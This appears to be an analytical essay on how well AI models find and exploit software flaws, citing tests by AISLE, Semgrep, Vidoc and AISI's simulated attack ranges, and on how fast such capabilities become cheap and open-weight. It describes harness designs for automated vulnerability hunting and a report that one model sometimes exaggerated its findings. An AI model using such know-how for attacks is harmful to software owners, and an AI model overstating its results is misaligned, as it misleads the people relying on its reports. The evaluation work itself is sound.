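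Someone then has to read each report. The table assumes this takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, as in the earlier example of checking costs.

| False-alarm rate | False reports | True reports | Cost of checking, per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 66,660 | 10 | $66,670 |
| 15% | 15,000 | 10 | $15,010 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | $1,010 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | $20 |

The 67% in the first row comes from Fort's test on repaired code. It probably overstates the false-alarm rate on ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like a faulty one. The 15% comes from *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which measured false-alarm rates of 15% to 46% for frontier models classifying functions as vulnerable or not. A model specialised in security had a rate of 9.7%, which would still mean about 9,700 false reports here.

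Token prices hardly affect these totals. At 2,000 tokens per function, running GPT-OSS-20b on all 100,000 functions costs about $22, while checking its reports costs $10,100 at a 1% false-alarm rate. A model 80 times as expensive would cost $1,760 to run, but if it found the same ten flaws with half as many false alarms, it would save about $5,000 in checking and cost less overall.

A harness can reduce false alarms by checking each finding a second time, as Anthropic's did. If two checks each let through 1% of false alarms and their mistakes are unrelated, together they let through 0.01% (the last row of the table). But two copies of the same model will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

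The other way to check a reported flaw is to run the program. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement corrupt the computer's memory, and standard tools reliably detect this when it happens. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 sent Firefox's developers 112 reports checked this way, and all of them were real. But the model first has to find an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than pointing to a suspicious line. The method also doesn't work for a program that accepts a forged certificate, because nothing crashes.

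Anthropic's figures don't include a false-alarm rate for Mythos comparable to AISLE's. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level for 98%. That is a good result for triage, but the reports had already been through Anthropic's filters. AISLE didn't test Mythos on the repaired function either, so these tests don't show how often Mythos would have raised the same false alarm.

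### Whole files instead of single functions

AISLE's models had only one function to examine. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026) gave models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, so they had to locate the function first. It tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus, giving each model eight attempts at each file.

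None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct finding. In three, the model's main finding identified the right function and explained part of the flaw. GPT-5.4 did this twice on FreeBSD and Qwen once on OpenBSD. In 18 more, the model mentioned the right function but put a different bug first. The other 59 missed the flaw or returned nothing.

Semgrep then gave the models only the faulty function, and they did far better. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and part of how it worked in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. On OpenBSD, every model except Gemini usually identified part of the problem, but complete explanations were rare. Opus gave one in eight attempts. In one attempt, DeepSeek R1 listed every part of the explanation but concluded that the code was safe.

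Price was a poor guide to success on whole files. Qwen mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight attempts, and Opus in none. On FreeBSD, Opus mentioned the right function seven times and Qwen once. Semgrep suggested using several different models together for this reason.

Semgrep described the whole-file test as following Anthropic's method, but Anthropic's model could run the software, check its guesses and try again, and Anthropic paid for about a thousand runs. Semgrep's models got a short prompt and eight attempts. The experiment shows that narrowing the input helps current models enormously. It provides little evidence about whether Mythos would have done better than Opus or Qwen with the same file and prompt, because Semgrep didn't publish results for Mythos under those conditions.

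### Vidoc's replication

A third company, Vidoc Security, built a harness closer to Anthropic's. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how it ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide a file into parts (42 in the FreeBSD case). The harness then started a separate agent on each part, and each agent could read the rest of the program to confirm or reject suspected vulnerabilities. Vidoc ran each model three times on each of five cases from Anthropic's announcement.

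| Software | What it does | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Operating system | Found, 3 of 3 | Found, 3 of 3 |
| Botan | Encryption and certificates | Found, 3 of 3 | Found, 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Operating system | Found, 3 of 3 | Not found, 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Video processing | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Encryption and certificates | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" meant the runs found useful leads but not the actual flaw. In the wolfSSL case, the best run found the right place and identified that a check was missing, but got wrong which check it was and what its absence would allow. A maintainer who acted on that report might have fixed the wrong thing.

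Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts and found it in all three of Vidoc's. The model and the flaw were the same, so most of the difference presumably comes from the harness. But GPT-5.4 also ran in Vidoc's harness and failed every time.

These models weren't cheap. Opus was still Anthropic's flagship line in April 2026, so Vidoc's result shows that the best models already on sale could find some of what Mythos had found. The search wasn't obviously cheaper either. Scanning one file cost up to $30, compared with an average of under $20 for one of Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD. Vidoc also started from files it knew contained a flaw, and it didn't report how many false alarms the agents raised in the other parts of those files, which is what a security team would most want to know.

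A later experiment came closer to matching Mythos cheaply. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate harness that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. This may be the flaw that Vidoc's more expensive models only partly understood. The success rate is unknown because this was a single experiment, on a flaw that Mythos had already found.

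### The model or the system

Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security work, the "moat", lies in the system around the model. A good system chooses what to examine, checks the answers and earns the trust of the software's maintainers. If small models are adequate at detection, a company can afford to run them over everything, and Fort argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" would turn up more flaws than a single brilliant one working from guesses about which code to examine.

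AISLE's own record shows that Mythos wasn't necessary to find vulnerabilities of this kind. Before Mythos existed, the company had found 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. Fort wrote that AISLE used a range of models and got its best results with ones that weren't Anthropic's. He didn't say which models found which vulnerabilities, so the record doesn't show that small models were enough.

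Critics replied that AISLE had skipped the hard part. Semgrep described this as "pulling the needle out of the haystack" before asking the models to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stressed that AISLE had not shown that a cheap model pointed at a large program would find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. It also objected that people cited the result as evidence for much more than AISLE had claimed. The Decoder, for example, headlined its report on the AISLE and Vidoc tests *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although it acknowledged in the article that neither company disputed the model's overall performance.

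Anthropic's costs show why this objection matters. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The full search cost up to $20,000. AISLE's single call on the right function cost a small fraction of a cent, but only because Anthropic had already paid for the search.

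Fort accepted most of the facts behind this criticism. The post itself said that the results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search, and that some prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider a particular kind of arithmetic. Fort answered that a well-designed harness produces the same narrow view of the code on its own, and that Anthropic's harness did this too when it ranked files and gave each to a separate agent. Fort also argued that the false alarms on the repaired code showed why the surrounding system is necessary.

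This answer is convincing about where to look, because a simple program can split software into functions and send every one to a cheap model for the $22 in the example above. It is less convincing about the hints. A harness could automatically identify which data comes from outside and prompt the model about common kinds of mistake one at a time, but each extra question could produce another false alarm. Someone still has to sort the real flaws from the false reports, and AISLE's experiment gives little reason to think the cheapest models can do that.

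Vidoc's OpenBSD result suggests that the system's effect depends on the model, although people arguing about "the system or the model" also assume that the two contribute separately. The good harness made a large difference to Opus and apparently none to GPT-5.4. As with repeated sampling, a better harness helps only a model that can sometimes recognise the flaw.

Cheap and open models seem competitive at detection in other kinds of software. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that Claude detected the most flaws in web software, while MiniMax, an open-weight model, did about as well as Google's and OpenAI's models. Two Qwen models did worst. All of the models missed one flaw, which was in a plugin for displaying images.

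### Was Mythos better at finding flaws at all?

If earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, a cheap model wouldn't need to be especially impressive to match Mythos at this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and found it surprisingly unclear.

Across 21 organisations whose software Epoch AI tracked, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have been much better at finding them, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a huge amount of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

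The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners before Mythos was tested on it. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

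Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Both curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare reported relatively few false alarms from Mythos. AISLE's cheap models did worst at avoiding false alarms.

The companies that used Mythos still needed people to check its work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the new models did best alongside experienced researchers who could tell a usable flaw from noise. XBOW, a company that tests security by simulating attacks, found Mythos extremely strong at reviewing source code but less strong at confirming that an exploit worked, and said it sometimes exaggerated the practical importance of its findings.

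### From a flaw to an exploit

The evidence for a large jump is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did.

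The small models AISLE tested could discuss exploits but didn't build any. Fort asked seven of them whether someone could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and all gave broadly sound answers. None found the method Mythos had used to get round the main practical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives that Fort thought plausible, but nobody tried them. Fort suggested that models like Mythos might have a real advantage here, though the gap might narrow if cheaper models had tools.

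In a test three months later, open-weight models had tools but still trailed the most capable models by a wide margin. CAISI and its British counterpart gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 descriptions of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 completed some of the earlier steps and scored 32% overall with partial credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before.

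Kimi K3 and the strongest models all received a description of the flaw at the start. A test of detection alone would therefore have shown no difference between them.

### Complete attacks on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out an attack from beginning to end. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with weaknesses that a model has to find and exploit in sequence. Every model has the same goal and token limit, so the comparisons are much fairer than any the companies made in April.

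AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best in that evaluation, averaged 16, and Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average. On separate expert-level tasks that each test one skill, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

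Another company's model matched Mythos within weeks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale with safeguards, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On the hardest single-skill tasks, Digital Today reports that AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos at 68.6%, too close to rank them. But GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's frontier model, so one expensive model had matched another. AISI then tested a newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

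In July AISI compared two cheaper open-weight models with older Anthropic models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Both compared better on narrow cyber tasks than on The Last Ones, a longer test on a cyber range. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and older model, on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the range.

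AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which is about as close to a true match as any test here.

| Pair of models | Cost per task, Anthropic's model | Cost per task, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model did the same work for about 1/45 of the cost. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices and includes only tasks that neither model ever failed, so it shows how large the saving can be on tasks that are easy for both.

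By December an open-weight model had also matched a Mythos model on long attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with the June version of Mythos on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the first range and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Both failed on the hardest range, Zero Energy.

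There were too few attempts to tell whether either model is better. The results are still a striking change from July, when Kimi K3 was far behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable cost for Mythos 5, so the test shows that the two models are roughly matched in ability, but not how much cheaper Kimi is. Kimi also has nearly 3 trillion parameters, while AISLE's claim was about models a tiny fraction of that size, none of which has a comparable result.

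The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no human defenders watching for intruders. AISI warned that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI also doesn't publish how many false leads each model had, but on a range these mostly use up the model's time and tokens, which reduces its successes.

Meanwhile, the strongest models had moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest flagships, with their safeguards switched off, finished the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. AISI's designers planted no route for an attacker in this range, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

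Irregular, another evaluator, found a similar gap on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges that require models to discover unknown flaws and prove that the flaws matter. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the most difficult group. Kimi K3 had no verified successes when it tried the same set earlier, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model could do relevant research on a flaw but didn't reach a proven result.

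## How quickly a capability becomes cheap and widely available

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Kimi matched on AISI's simulated networks. The lag between a closed model and an open-weight model that matches it is one way to measure how fast a capability spreads. Researchers also track how quickly the price of achieving a given score falls, regardless of who sells the model, and how long a developer's cheaper models take to match its flagship.

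These measures can differ widely. A customer who wants a lower bill can switch as soon as any company sells the same capability for less, but someone who wants a model that no company or government can withdraw has to wait for open weights, even if a closed model already does the job cheaply.

### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI made an early estimate of how quickly capabilities get cheaper in March 2025. It chose milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. For each milestone, it listed the models that reached the score at a new lowest price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their price per million tokens over time. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

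The top of that range, 900-fold a year, is based on very little data. It seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, which fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The fitted line goes through only four models, and the annual rate assumes the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

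The same data show how long each of GPT-4's scores took to become available at a tenth of GPT-4's price.

| Test | GPT-4's score | First model at a tenth of the price or less | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 67% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 3 months |
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 23% | Mixtral 8x22B | 10 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 33% | Claude 3 Haiku | 12 months |
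| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences between answers) | 1,186 points | Llama 3 70B | 13 months |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 86% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 months |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, four points above GPT-4, but it scored about 20 points below GPT-4 on MMLU. HumanEval's exercises are short and public, so the result probably overstates the cheaper model's programming ability.

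### Counting the tokens as well

A price per token also misses how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They took token prices from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. Their regression has the form

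log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × score + b × date

The number b measures how fast the price falls over time among models with the same score. Scores are on a stretched scale, where moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. Gundlach and colleagues' main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer choosing on score and price would have ignored it.

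Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given capability fell about 5- to 10-fold a year because of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition. Competition keeps open-weight prices close to cost, so a fall in them mostly reflects better technology. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year. After accounting for this, algorithmic improvements, including better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, lowered open-weight prices about 3-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attributed the faster fall in closed-model prices to competition reducing profit margins.

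The table applies this method to their results on two benchmarks. The last three columns multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Practice version of AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The factor for competition is whatever the other two factors don't explain. Closed developers may also have improved their serving methods faster than the companies that host open models, and the competition factor would include that effect too.

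The factor attributed to algorithms depends on which models the analysis includes. When the sample included every open-weight model, the price of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the drop expected from cheaper hardware alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to developers distilling ever-better frontier models into small ones.

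Estimates of how fast prices fall are most uncertain for software work. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, but they had only 13 data points, and the result is also consistent with no fall at all.

### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons why their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. They counted tokens as well as price, they left out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

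In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million for that score. Its price per token was nearly three times as high, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is roughly fivefold at an annual rate. A study of token prices alone would have shown an increase.

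Epoch AI now considers its own 2025 study weak evidence on this question. The study did not account for reasoning models. Leaked questions and training aimed at the tests also probably affected its benchmarks more than most.

Prices also fall faster for scores that models have only recently reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a similar pattern across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price of a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. The average was 13-fold. One possible reason for the fast early decline is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors arrive.

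Their most dramatic example is from that early period. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 as much.

The cost of reaching a given score on coding tests may also have fallen fast. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimates that, on two of these tests, it halves about every two months, a 64-fold fall per year.

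### How long a tenfold gap lasts

If a result costs $1 with the best model today, the time until someone sells the same result for 10 cents follows from the yearly fall in price:

months to close a gap = 12 × ln(size of gap) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Tenfold gap | 80-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores | 52 months | 99 months |
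| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end of main range | 17 months | 33 months |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end of main range | 12 months | 23 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 11 months | 21 months |
| 31-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, highest scores | 8 months | 15 months |

If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a tenfold gap closes in 12 to 17 months. The last column applies these rates to the 80-fold gap in list price between Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5. It is only a rough guide, because the rates describe the cost of a benchmark run rather than list price, and the two models use different numbers of tokens.

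Individual capabilities can become cheap much faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that on the AIME practice test, models costing $0.10 per run matched the score of $1.00 models after only about three months. But competition mathematics is a very narrow task, and most of the other tests in these studies are also fairly narrow. Nobody has a good estimate of how quickly the ability to complete week-long projects becomes cheap.

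The cost of finishing a job falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. As a reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article, real work also needs retries, checking and a person to approve the result. Suppose an answer costs $1 in tokens and $10 in a lawyer's time. If the token cost falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops by 8%, from $11.00 to $10.08.

Prices probably didn't fall mainly because investors were covering AI companies' losses. Prices for open-weight models also fell, by between four- and fivefold a year on the two benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues could measure, and the companies hosting those models have less reason to sell at a loss for years.

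### Why the newest models get more expensive to run

The cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, even as older levels of performance got cheaper. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, so setting the new record costs ten times as much as setting the old one did. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

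Each of these growth rates comes from only five to seven record-setting models, so the exact figures are uncertain. The data end in November 2025, before the list price cuts of late 2026.

Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more per answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, models improved only about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond. Higher spending mattered much less on the AIME practice test and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning can improve the skills they test without making each answer longer.

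### From a flagship to the same company's cheaper tier

Village reports that companies now release cheap closed models within weeks of their flagships, as with Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. But the cheap model may not match the flagship's ability. Haiku 5.5 scores more than 20 points below Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, so a customer who needs Opus-level results on that range of work still has to wait for a cheap model that can produce them.

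The time a cheaper tier takes to reach the flagship's score is a better measure. On the same index, the mid-tier GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks, at 15% of the cost per task. That is much faster than the averages in the price studies would suggest.

The lag also varies by subject within a single pair of models. GPT-4o-mini came out two months after GPT-4o, at about 1/29 of the price. In Epoch AI's data, it matched GPT-4o's 79% on a set of mathematics problems but scored below 50% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 53%. A model that cheap first reached 53% in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

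Village also measured how the cost of a fixed level of capability falls when buyers can choose any company's model. A task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 cost about 2 cents with a newer model by the end of October 2026, a fall of roughly 20-fold a year. Village found that a tenfold fall used to take more than a year and now takes months, and that cheaper models catch up with recent launches sooner than they did with earlier ones. Some of this acceleration may be an illusion, because prices fall fastest just after a level first appears, and the data for the newest models cover only that early period.

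### From closed models to open weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
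|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These lags are the shortest that users experience, because the gap grows each day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind and still the best open model. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

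The lag also varies by country. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, matched the level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, which puts it about three months behind Kimi. Village similarly finds that new American open models typically arrive three months after a Chinese model of the same level. The best models from the rest of the world are about ten months behind American ones.

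Other estimates of the lag use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the average gap on Epoch AI's general index and adds its own estimate based on the length of tasks that models can finish. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks. For cyberattack skills, AISI used its own tests in July 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from Epoch AI.

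| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, given by Mozilla | General index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an older estimate of four to eight months for the general lag. The estimates agree fairly well for such different methods, and the lag seems somewhat longer for cyberattacks than for general ability.

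It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range for cyber tasks was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and in December 2026 AISI found that the 4-to-7-month gap had broadly held. The average lag over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat since the summer of 2024, although the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking. Dborin's title jokes about extrapolating the Index trend, which reached zero on 3 December 2026 when extended in a straight line. On that date, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

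Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using a single trend line to describe how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, defined by early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, one company takes the lead with a new method, then others work out the method and close the gap. They find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras give only two such comparisons, which is too few to treat the halving as a law. The cycles matter more than the halving for forecasting, because an average lag measured in the middle of an era may underestimate how long others will take to match a capability that depends on a method they haven't yet worked out.

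### Which model is the best buy

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be poor value for money. Village measured this by finding the most capable model that each of 201 budgets could buy for each task. The budgets ranged from 1% to 300% of what GPT-5 costs at high effort.

Open-weight models were the best buy at 41% of these budgets at the end of June 2026, 20% at the end of September and 3% at the end of October. Most of the drop came from two OpenAI releases, GPT-6 Luna in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and from Haiku 5.5. The October share is the lowest in a series that starts in early 2024.

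The share has always risen and fallen sharply, though. It rose from 7% in June 2025 to 52% three months later, just after DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp. After each peak it fell by about half or more within a quarter, as closed developers responded with cheaper models.

The measure exaggerates these swings because it gives the whole budget to the best model. If a closed model becomes slightly better than an open one at the same cost, the open model's share drops to zero, even though it works as well as before. The result also depends on the range of budgets. When Village widened it to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share in October rose from 3% to 16%, because tiny open models are still the best at the lowest budgets. The costs are for hosted models and may differ from what a company would pay to run models on its own hardware.

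Still, the change since 2025 is large. Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that open models held most of the low- and mid-cost positions on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models held the top. By the end of October 2026, open models held only 5 of the 21 places on Village's list of best buys, all in the cheaper half. Closed developers distill their own flagships, and they may also benefit from serving far more traffic, which lowers the cost per token. They also release families of models that cover nearly every price, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families alone held 11 of the 21 places.

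In late 2026, a customer who can't use one company's flagship model will usually find that the cheapest substitute is another closed developer's model or a cheaper model from the same company. The developer or a government can withdraw that substitute too. Open weights matter most to people who expect that to happen, and an open-weight model that is second-best at its price may be good enough for them.

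### Models that run at home

Some models with open weights are still too large for an ordinary user to run. Stored at one byte each, the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about twenty of the 141 GB accelerators in the earlier example.

Models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to catch up, and how much longer depends on the task. In Epoch AI's data, Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that fits on a good gaming graphics card, equalled GPT-4o's science score after seven months. Llama 3.1 8B took 16 months to equal GPT-4's score on HumanEval. The data run to early 2025, almost two years after GPT-4 came out, and by then no model small enough for a home computer had matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU. Phi 4 fell short on that test, although it had beaten GPT-4 by 20 points on the science questions.

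MMLU covers 57 academic subjects and requires a lot of factual knowledge, which small models have little room to store. More recently, VibeThinker-3B's results in mathematics and science showed the same split between reasoning and knowledge. A home user can therefore expect to run a model with a narrow reasoning skill within months, but may wait years for one with the original model's breadth of knowledge.

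### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs don't necessarily erase the lead of the biggest companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two things that happen when developers learn to get more from the same computing power. More people can afford to build a model of any given ability (the access effect), and every developer can build a better model with its existing budget (the performance effect). The companies with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others get them later.

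Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on a model and a small one spends $10 million, and efficiency improves tenfold each year. (All three figures are invented.) After two years, the small company can build what the large one has today. If the large company still spends $1 billion then, it will get a hundred times as much for the money and remain two years ahead. If it instead quadruples its budget every year, the small company will match the model the large one builds a year from now about 2.6 years after that model is built.

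The largest AI budgets are in fact growing at about that rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet open-weight developers have stayed only months behind, a much shorter lag than in the example. They can copy published methods, learn from other models' output and see from a competitor's product what is possible. Their own budgets are also growing.

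Other models can fully catch up with the leading model on narrow tasks, because it can't improve on a perfect score. The leading model can still extend its lead on open-ended work, as OpenAI's newest models did on AISI's hardest range.

### Whether benchmarks flatter cheap models

Nearly all these rates and lags depend on public benchmarks. Developers of cheap models can train for those tests, deliberately or not, which makes their models seem to catch up sooner than they do. Private and newly made tests are the best way to check for this.

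Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old, on Raschka's general index, so its lag on public tests was about two months. Its lag was about five months on AISI's new cyber ranges, which it can't have seen in training. There it performed about as well as Mythos 5, the same underlying model as the older Fable 5. Part of the difference may be because the new tests covered cybersecurity, and Moonshot had removed security material from the model's training. AISI also ran too few attempts to rule out a lag somewhat shorter or longer than five months.

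Its predecessor had a wider gap. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2% on CAISI and AISI's test of building exploits from known flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The general index alone would have badly understated the American lead in that skill.

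Cheap models look better on other checks. Mozilla's estimate based on task length is 4.4 months, almost the same as the four months on Epoch AI's general index. VibeThinker-3B also did well on programming contests held too recently to be in its training data.

Expensive models can also do better on benchmarks than at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index. If public tests overrate every model, they may still rank them correctly, and a lag depends only on the ranking. But the cyber results suggest that public tests overrate open models more than closed ones, perhaps enough to understate the lag in that field by about three months.

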